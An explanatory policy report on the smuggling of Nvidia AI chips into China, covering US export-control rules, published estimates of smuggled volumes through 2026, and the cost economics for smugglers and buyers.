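# What determines whether AI chips are smuggled into China on a large scale

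## US export controls and the seven factors behind smuggling

AI chips are processors that do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. US companies design the most capable ones. Since October 2022 the United States has barred anyone from sending those chips to China without a licence, and a smuggling trade has grown up since. Smuggling here means physically moving such chips into mainland China in breach of US export controls. It does not include a Chinese company renting chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, which US law treats separately.

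A year into the ban, very few AI chips were being smuggled into China, and nobody knew whether that would last. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Grunewald and Aird (2023) identified seven factors that would affect whether and when smuggling became large-scale. To follow their reasoning, readers need to know what the chips are and how US law can apply to chips sold in Kuala Lumpur.

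### Chips, servers and clusters

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, first sold GPUs for video games. They also suit AI because both graphics and AI involve many simple calculations that can run in parallel. Export controls chiefly concern Nvidia's data-centre chips, namely the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and their successors.

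Buyers usually receive AI chips in servers, metal boxes that each hold eight chips together with their memory, cooling and connections. Nvidia's own server, the DGX H100, weighs 123 kg. Other manufacturers, such as Supermicro, build equivalents around Nvidia's parts. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to mainly move complete servers.

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers as the model processes trillions of words of text. A job that keeps 25,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip about 6,000 years. Developers therefore split the work across a cluster of chips, which must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the connections between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that a frontier model at the time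 required thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. A laboratory could in theory use fewer or older chips, but training would cost more and take longer.

Smugglers deal almost entirely in Nvidia's chips. Grunewald and Aird confined their scenarios to Nvidia because experts and buyers considered its products the best value for training large models. Google's Tensor Processing Units came closest, but Google kept them in its own data centres at the time, so nobody could buy and divert them. AMD and Cerebras were possible future rivals. Having one dominant supplier probably makes the controls easier to enforce than if many companies sold chips near the state of the art.

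### How a US control follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its Export Administration Regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a country. They therefore apply to an Nvidia chip even if it never enters the United States. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, may make the chip, another company may build it into a server, and a distributor may sell the server.

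BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the chip controls, also contains a foreign direct product rule. Under it, US law covers a foreign-made chip if the seller knows the chip is bound for China and either the chip or the factory that made it is the direct product of certain US technology or software.

Until late 2026 Nvidia generally needed no licence to sell to a distributor in Singapore or Malaysia, and the distributor needed none to supply an ordinary local data centre. A breach occurred when somebody shipped the chips on to China or sold them to a buyer who was going to. This step, at which chips leave the lawful supply chain, is called diversion. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also depended on the buyer's ownership. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a commentary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on BIS guidance of May 2026, explains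 that a seller needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even when the company takes delivery elsewhere.

Grunewald and Aird point out that the US government's power to prosecute or fine a foreign seller for breaching export controls depends on whether the seller has a presence in the United States, whether an extradition treaty applies, and whether the local government will help. A distributor that the US government cannot punish has little reason to check its customers.

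BIS is also small for the task. In 2023 it had about 550 staff, about 240 of them in enforcement, and nine export control officers abroad. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. These officers make end-use checks, which are mostly visits to confirm that goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS carried out about 1,000 checks in 2021 across all the products it controls. When it finds a violation, it can fine the company, seize the goods, work with the Justice Department on a prosecution, or add the company to the Entity List, which restricts what anyone may sell to that company.

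### Performance thresholds and the rules since 2022

A controlled chip is one that may not go to China without a US licence. BIS decides which chips those are by setting a performance threshold, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The same calculation gives about 15,800 for the H100. Multiplying by bit length makes it possible to compare a chip that works fast on short, less precise numbers with one that works more slowly on longer, more precise ones.

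The 2022 rule drew its line at 4,800, just below the A100. But it caught a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800, which Grunewald and Aird judged not much worse than the originals. BIS closed that opening a year later, and the rules have kept moving:

- October 2022: BIS required a licence to send chips of the A100's class and above to China, and reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which means that refusal is the default.
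- October 2023: BIS dropped the connection-speed test, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explains, and added a test of performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip). The new test caught some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to a wider group of countries.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration announced in May it would not enforce.
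- April 2025: the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 limits, and in July it reversed course.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to licensed sales of the H200, an improved H100, through case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS required licences for chips that will give Chinese companies significant computing power from data centres abroad, and for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary.

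According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said it made the 2023 change because chips below the first limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

The January 2026 rule changed how BIS handles licence applications to send the H200 to China, but only for exports from the United States itself. A company that applies to re-export the chip to China from Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. The rule did not raise the performance threshold. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 line, so it remains a controlled chip, and one that reaches China without a licence is still smuggled.

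### The seven factors

Grunewald and Aird published on 4 October 2023, three weeks before the second BIS rule appeared in the Federal Register, so their analysis assumed that Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. The seven factors concern whether anyone would attempt large-scale smuggling, which they treated separately from how many chips such an attempt could move.

1. The quality gap between the chips that China can obtain lawfully and those on sale elsewhere. A wider gap means more smuggling. It grows as foreign chips improve against a fixed threshold, and Grunewald and Aird cited an estimate that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, doubles about every two years. It shrinks if Chinese manufacturers catch up, if Chinese companies can rent good chips abroad, or if BIS relaxes the threshold.
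2. The lawful supply of chips in China. Less supply means more smuggling, even if the lawful chips are as good as any, because a company that cannot get enough of them has nowhere else to go. Supply depends on how many chips TSMC makes and on the share that Nvidia sets aside for China. Grunewald and Aird blamed shortage for most of the smuggling in 2023, and guessed that it would almost have vanished had there been enough A800s and H800s.
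3. Willingness to spend. Buyers who will spend more will pay a smuggler's premium. They also want more chips than the lawful supply can provide, and will presumably put up with more diplomatic trouble to get them. A decision by China's leaders to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would push spending up, and an economic slump would push it down.
4. The monetary cost of smuggling. Lower costs mean more smuggling. Grunewald and Aird thought the overhead fairly low beside the price of the chips themselves, though they were very unsure of their figures, and they expected smugglers to benefit from economies of scale.
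5. The non-monetary costs. Here too, lower costs mean more smuggling. Proof of state-backed smuggling might damage China's standing or its relations with its neighbours. On the other hand, smuggling into Russia did not seem to have done much further harm to Russia's standing, so the effect could be small.
6. Political and personal dynamics within the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. These could push either way.
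7. Enforcement. Smuggling falls as BIS and other agencies give it higher priority or receive more resources. Even with no new countermeasures, Grunewald and Aird saw perhaps a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of its reaching that level.

They expected smuggling to increase, mainly because the quality gap would widen and Chinese buyers would be willing to spend more on chips. The gap was almost certain to widen as long as BIS left the threshold unchanged. The spending prediction depended on AI systems becoming more powerful and useful, and China's weak economy in 2023 gave some reason to doubt it. BIS instead tightened the rules that same month, which immediately widened the gap, and in 2026 it offered a licensed route to better chips, which could narrow it.

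Grunewald and Aird were least sure about the non-monetary costs and the party-state. They did not try to predict the party-state's behaviour and left it to further research. This is a large gap because the large operations they had in mind involved the Chinese state's support, or at least its tacit approval. CNAS attributed the smuggling that existed in 2023 more to independent entrepreneurs than to sophisticated state-backed networks. An entrepreneur weighs the seven factors differently from a government. The quality gap, the shortage and the buyers' budgets affect him only through the price that somebody in China will pay, and China's diplomatic standing hardly matters to him.

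CNAS built on the same research and added a consideration missing from the seven factors, the number of controlled chips in the world. If the control threshold stays fixed, more and more new products exceed it, and forecasters expected the market for AI chips to grow by about 30% a year. CNAS estimated that about a million exported controlled chips already existed. A growing stock gives smugglers more chances to divert chips and makes any one diverted order less conspicuous, though it gives nobody a new motive to smuggle.

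Grunewald and Aird defined large-scale smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and the H100. They called the figure somewhat arbitrary, but it matched one estimate of how many A100s OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and they thought that many chips a year could sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about the next five years. Leading laboratories were then working with clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Meta had begun building one with 16,000 A100s in 2022, and the start-up Inflection was planning one with 22,000 H100s. At eight chips per server, 25,000 chips would fill about 3,100 servers weighing nearly 400 tonnes. China's legal purchases were much larger. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had recently ordered between 200,000 and 500,000 of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

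The definition is based on the number of chips, not their computing power, although one H100 has about three times the TPP of an A100. Analysts now often count in H100-equivalents instead, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. The choice of unit made little difference for 2023, because Grunewald and Aird's estimate of smuggling that year was in the hundreds of chips, at most a few per cent of their threshold.

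## How much smuggling has emerged

Every figure for the size of the smuggling trade is an estimate. Smugglers hide their shipments, BIS reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China, and Nvidia often does not know where a server goes after a distributor sells it. Researchers have relied on court cases, news reports, online advertisements and customs records. Their central estimates range from hundreds of chips in 2023 to hundreds of thousands in 2025.

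### The starting point in 2023

Grunewald and Aird's 2023 estimate was hundreds of chips, and they were 95% confident that the true number was between 25 and 5,000.

Grunewald and Aird forecast that smugglers would get about 5,500 cutting-edge chips into China in 2025, and gradually more each year after, if they had at least the tacit approval of the Chinese state, tried to operate on a large scale, and faced no new countermeasures. The interval for 2025 ran from 150 to 200,000 chips, with about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

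The low number for 2023 fitted what journalists were finding. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) recounts that early reports described sales of tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s. Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 ban, so finding one on sale in Shenzhen was weak evidence of smuggling. By 2024 reporters were meeting brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, mostly H100s. Nvidia launched the H100 after the ban began, so these chips could not have come from stockpiles built before it.

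### Counting the sellers

Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS in June 2025, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the researchers chose, combines the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result is their estimate, and the spread of results gives the range.

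The main calculation is short:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

Grunewald and Fist based their range for the number of sellers on a Wall Street Journal report that about 70 distributors in China were openly advertising controlled chips in mid-2024. They used 38 to 150, because some advertisers may have had nothing to sell and some of the largest sellers may not advertise. They assumed that each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges' endpoints are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. They gave a 20% chance that cloud companies in Southeast Asia were also diverting chips in bulk, which raises their estimate.

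The number of chips per seller is the weakest part of this estimate. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 sellers would have moved 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. They assumed a higher average because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That is reasonable, since one large trader can outsell dozens of small ones. But relying on press reports could bias the estimate in either direction, because reporters are more likely to hear about a big order than a small one, yet may miss the most professional operations altogether.

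As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips, but only some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, and some listings were probably fake. Unsold stock in one month also doesn't measure a year's imports. The listings are better evidence that sellers were easy to find than of how many chips they sold.

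*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, counted each of the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100-equivalent, reasoning that smugglers would mostly have moved H100s and the similar H200s. For 2025, Zakaria's simulation gave 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. Growth seemed likely because Nvidia was now shipping the B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, and the US government had restricted the H20 that spring.

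Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 rose by 30% from 240,000 because of one case, in which US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

### Working from known cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, contains the most elaborate estimate. It puts total smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would equal roughly a third of the computing power in China.

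Epoch AI built two models of chip smuggling into China. One estimates how many chips leave the legal supply chain outside China to be smuggled in, and the other estimates how many smuggled chips reach users inside China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the models should give about the same total if both are sound.

The diversion model starts from court and press allegations about smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed and counted about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for another 111,000.

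Epoch AI then discounted each case for the chance that the chips never reached China. It let the Supermicro figure vary between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion, and let the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero. It subtracted about another 20% for false or exaggerated reports. Finally, it divided the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, using a median of about 25%.

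Single numbers can stand in for the ranges to show how this works. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, because it samples each input from its whole range, and multiplying the inputs' middle values does not give the exact median of their product. Without the case-by-case discounts, the same arithmetic would give about 900,000.

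The result depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its median on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and considered rates from 10% to 80%. It argued that investigators catch a larger share of chip smuggling than of crimes such as drug smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. The next table shows the simplified calculation at different detection rates, with and without Megaspeed.

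| Detection rate | Half of Megaspeed's missing chips smuggled | None smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 140,000 |

(All figures are in H100-equivalents.)

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. If it smuggled none, Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips should fall by roughly a quarter or a third.

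Other news suggests that less of the smuggling has emerged. Grunewald cites a report in The Information about a former Megaspeed executive, based on two people who know her. She reportedly helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. All of Epoch AI's cases together involve only 157,000 chips. If the report is accurate and few chips appear in both counts, Epoch AI's database covers at most 40% of the smuggled chips, and an 80% detection rate is far too optimistic. But the overlap is unknown, and so is how many of the chips in the report arrived after 2025.

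### Working from the market in China

Like the CNAS model, Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, and it uses the same ranges for 2024. Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened the range for that year to 20 to 200 sellers. It also raised the ceiling on sales per seller for April to July 2025, when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times had found one dealer that sold nearly $400 million worth of chips in that period.

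Some buyers arrange their own imports without a dealer, so Epoch AI scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined estimate is 660,000, closer to the other model's median of 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because both models have a long upper tail. A very high draw from either one raises the average more than a very low draw can lower it.

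Epoch AI also restated the earlier estimates in common units, with 90% intervals:

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
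| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ less in the number of chips than in total computing power. Epoch AI thought that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk did, and each of those has more than twice the computing power of an H100. For 2024, they differed on how many of the chips were older A100s.

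The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker support than it looks, because all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. The diversion model is the only large component with its own evidence, which comes mostly from two cases.

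The estimates are also little help in telling when smuggling rose or fell within a year. Epoch AI spread its 2024 total across the quarters in line with Nvidia's production of H100s a quarter earlier. For 2025, it assumed that sellers could sell more while the H20 was restricted, and its quarterly figures rise at that point only because of this assumption. Working out how smugglers responded to a change in the rules therefore requires looking at prices and individual cases.

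### Customs records and the flow in 2026

Customs records offer a check that does not depend on counting sellers, because two countries' records of the same trade should roughly match. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips. That would be roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips through the end of 2025, via Malaysia alone.

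The closest thing to an estimate for 2026 comes from Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. They explain that much of this gap has an innocent cause. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

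The more telling clue is the average price of the servers that reached China by way of Malaysia and Indonesia, which Nanos and colleagues calculate at $350,000 to $450,000. That is far too much for an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They put the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for the year, but don't make clear which shipments this covers. If it was all eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would amount to about 220,000 chips, which is close to the estimates for the whole of 2025. Some of the trade may have been lawful, since it included ordinary servers and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered China under the new US licences by November 2026.

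SemiAnalysis also gives a much larger figure. It tracked the supply chain itself and concluded that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. A November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, converted this to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. The real number is probably lower because a data centre also has to power cooling, networking and the rest of the server. Grunewald notes that the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers would have needed over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case, so each needed at least 1.25 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 1.2 million chips.

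Even a million chips would be more than double Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025. Smuggling in 2026 may explain part of the difference. SemiAnalysis's total is harder for outsiders to judge because it relies partly on private sources, whereas CNAS and ChinaTalk published their code.

Public documents that name individual chips show almost none of this smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. In Chinese procurement records covering about six months, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement. Some smugglers have told reporters that they label their servers as tea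 or toys, which could hide them from a search of trade data.

### Nvidia's view of the scale

Nvidia disputed for years that there was a problem. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly denied that China was getting the most advanced chips and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

By October 2026 Nvidia had softened its position. When a security firm reported 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, the company responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). On 3 December its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking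 Committee*).

The amount of computing power smuggled into China is small relative to the world total but very large for China. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia can fairly say that smuggling makes little difference to its sales. But it is also about as much as the US laboratory xAI had at the end of 2025, and more than the roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents that, by ChinaTalk's count, China had bought lawfully from foreign companies.

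The smuggled share also depends on whether one counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes them and gets a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 16% of them smuggled. Its figures imply that about a quarter of the chips physically in China were smuggled, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of a third. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power.

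### How the 2023 forecast held up

Grunewald and Aird forecast a number of chips, so their forecast should be compared with estimates in chips. Using Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 H100-equivalents would make the error look nearly twice as large. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about 50 times theirs, and ChinaTalk's is about 40 times theirs. Both medians are above 200,000, the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval. But the intervals overlap. The true number for 2025 could be 150,000, for example, which is within Grunewald and Aird's 2023 interval, though near the top.

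There is less doubt that smuggling passed the threshold of 25,000 chips a year. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 16,000 chips. Some chips may be counted in both figures, but either flow would pass 25,000 within months if it continued, even without allowing for undetected smuggling. So the event that Grunewald and Aird gave a 20% chance almost certainly happened. Events given that chance should happen one time in five, so this alone doesn't discredit their forecast, but their median is harder to defend.

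Grunewald and Aird expected only 5,500 chips from a deliberate large-scale effort, but the conditions of their forecast may not have been met. Most of the smugglers who have come to light look like traders out for profit, and it is unclear how many had state approval. Grunewald and Fist thought in 2025 that "a concerted smuggling effort is indeed underway", which suggests that Grunewald, at least, considers the main condition met. If it was not, the forecast looks worse, because Grunewald and Aird would presumably have expected fewer chips without such an effort.

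The forecast was also conditional on nobody taking new measures against smuggling. Arrests and audits should have reduced the flow, so they don't explain why the median was too low. The October 2023 ban on the A800 and H800 doesn't explain it either, since the forecast already assumed that people would try to smuggle chips.

Grunewald and Aird underestimated how many chips people could move once they tried. Their number was low partly because of a general sense that smuggling in bulk "is harder in practice than it seems from afar". In the same month, CNAS made a bolder forecast, a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Its later median estimate for that year was 11 times higher.

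## When smuggling pays: prices in China and the cost of moving chips

A trader smuggles a server into China when he expects to profit and can find a buyer there who has no better offer. Each of the seven factors Grunewald and Aird listed affects the trader's decision, the buyer's decision, or both.

### The seller's decision and the buyer's decision

A seller supplies a smuggled chip when:

(1 − loss rate) × price in China > price abroad + handling costs + expected penalties

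The loss rate is the share of smuggled shipments that never reach a paying buyer, because officials seize them, thieves take them or something else goes wrong. The seller buys every chip but earns money only on those that arrive, so losses reduce the left side but not the right. Handling costs cover staff, offices, freight, taxes and middlemen. Expected penalties are the cost of a punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, averaged over all the chips the seller moves.

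A buyer takes the chip when:

value of the chip − price in China − non-monetary cost > net value of the best alternative

A smuggled chip's value is what its computing power is worth to the buyer over its working life. Its non-monetary drawbacks include the risk of fraud, the lack of manufacturer support and any trouble with governments. The buyer could instead buy a lawful chip, rent a chip abroad, or go without. The first two options are worth the value of their computing power minus what they cost, and going without is worth zero.

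The price in China appears in both conditions. Rearranging the first gives the lowest price a seller will accept:

lowest price = (price abroad + handling costs + expected penalties) ÷ (1 − loss rate)

Smuggling happens when some buyer would pay more than that. The seven factors fit in as follows:

| Factor | Whose decision | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | Buyer | How much worse the lawful or rented chip is |
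| Lawful supply in China | Buyer | Whether a lawful chip is on offer, and its price |
| Willingness to spend | Buyer | Value of computing power |
| Monetary cost of smuggling | Seller | Handling costs and losses in transit |
| Non-monetary costs | Buyer, and any state that backs the seller | Non-monetary cost |
| Party-state dynamics | Both | Pressure on buyers, access to lawful chips, help or obstruction for sellers |
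| Enforcement | Mainly the seller | Loss rate, expected penalties and handling costs |

Some of the factors multiply each other. Suppose a buyer can choose between a smuggled chip and a lawful one. His gain from choosing the smuggled chip is:

(value per unit of computing power × difference in computing power) − difference in price − non-monetary cost

If computing power becomes twice as valuable to a Chinese buyer, closing the quality gap between lawful and smuggled chips is worth twice as much to him. A shortage of lawful chips also matters more, because each missing chip would have earned him more. But if there is no quality gap and lawful chips are plentiful, he spends his bigger budget on lawful chips, and demand for smuggled ones doesn't rise.

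The model assumes that smugglers can buy as many chips as they want at the price abroad. But in August 2023, demand for Nvidia's chips far exceeded supply in China and probably worldwide, and Grunewald and Aird thought even an efficient smuggling operation might not have found many to buy. They set their scenarios in 2025 partly for that reason. In 2023, Nvidia was planning to roughly triple H100 production in 2024, to between 1.5 and 2 million chips.

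### What it costs to move a chip

Grunewald and Aird costed two hypothetical operations. In the first, many shell companies in several countries place small orders with Nvidia's distributors, averaging about 100 chips a year each. In the second, about two working cloud companies buy in bulk, around 8,000 chips a year each, and send most of them to China while renting out the rest. The estimates are for 2025, with 95% intervals in brackets:

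| | Many shell companies | A few cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in the year | 1,500 (10–190,000) | 14,000 (900–210,000) |
| Chance of more than 25,000 chips | 13% | 33% |
| Added cost per chip | $4,700 ($93–$410,000) | $580 ($60–$10,000) |
| Added cost as a share of the price | 25% (0.4%–2,400%) | 3.2% (0.2%–70%) |
| Loss of computing power per dollar | 20% (0.4%–96%) | 3.0% (0.2%–41%) |

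The percentages assume an even split between A100s at $10,000 and H100s at $35,000. For the shell companies, the added cost is 47% of an A100's price but only 14% of an H100's.

That difference arises because most of the cost does not depend on the chip's price. It goes on salaries, offices, legal fees and, for the cloud companies, data-centre space and other hardware. Freight comes to less than a dollar per chip in both scenarios. The overhead therefore adds a smaller percentage to the price of more expensive chips. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States. At the same dollar cost per chip, the shell companies would add about $38,000 to that, or 7%, and the cloud companies less than $5,000, or under 1%.

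The cloud scenario is cheaper per chip even though it involves running a real business. Grunewald and Aird were surprised by this themselves. They put the cost of one such company at about $2.4 million a year, and with their central assumptions it would deliver about 6,300 chips:

8,000 bought × 80% diverted × 98% arriving ≈ 6,300

That is under $400 a chip, and Grunewald and Aird's full simulation gives a median of $580. The same fixed costs spread over only a few hundred chips would make the cost per chip prohibitive, which explains why the upper ends of the intervals are so high. They also expected both kinds of operation to grow with the market, since distributors would stock more chips and bulk orders would become more common.

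Evidence published since then is consistent with economies of scale. In Epoch AI's database, the Supermicro case and the disputed Megaspeed case each centre on one company placing very large orders, although large cases are also more likely to be discovered. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) found a similar pattern among sellers. In its article *倒卖B300* (2026), a man whose firm procures servers for Chinese companies says that the better-organised channel sells B300s in batches of at least 128 servers. A batch that size would cost about $70 million at the US price, far more than most middlemen in Shenzhen have, and Caijing concludes that the large profits go to transit companies based abroad.

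Grunewald and Aird described their cost assumptions as "based mostly on our intuitions" and spent less time on them than on the quantities. They also left out several things a trader has to count.

The first is profit. Both estimates assume that smugglers charge only enough to break even. That is plausible if the Chinese state runs the operation, but a private trader will charge whatever buyers will pay.

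The list of costs also has no separate item for fines, prison or the extra pay that people want for risking them. Some workers may not know the risk they are taking. One middleman told Caijing that he had arranged transport for two B300 servers in March and April 2026. He said he thought 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) would be a fair cut because a friend had told him the servers cost 60,000 to 70,000 yuan each. He later found out that the pair was worth over 10 million yuan.

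China also charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong. Caijing describes a sale of AMD servers that stalled in September 2026 partly because the seller would bear only 10%. The tax on a $550,000 server would be about $72,000, nearly twice the shell companies' overhead, though business buyers can often recover value-added tax, so the true cost may be smaller.

The main result still holds after adding these items. Moving an AI chip costs little compared with buying one, mostly because chips are so small for their value.

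### The price record

#### 2023 to 2025

Grunewald and Aird collected three prices from China in 2023. The makers of a video on Bilibili valued four H100s at 1.2 million yuan, or about $42,000 each, against a normal price of $35,000. That is a premium of 20%, though Grunewald and Aird give it as 25%. Reuters found A100s at $19,150 against $10,000, a premium of 91%. The A800, which Nvidia could still lawfully sell in China, was reportedly going for $36,500 against a list price of $15,000, a premium of over 140%. Nobody had to smuggle an A800, so that premium can only have come from shortage. If shortage could more than double the price of a lawful chip, it probably accounted for much of the premium on smuggled chips too.

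By 2024 the sales were larger. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes a shipment of more than 2,000 chips for $103 million, or about $50,000 each. Epoch AI values the same chips at about $50 million before the smuggler's markup, which implies that the price doubled. It values the 4,800 chips in another deal at $180 million, and they sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%. The premiums differ partly because Epoch AI uses a reference price of about $25,000 a chip for the first deal and $37,500 for the second. The prices in China were nearly the same. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips generally sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges.

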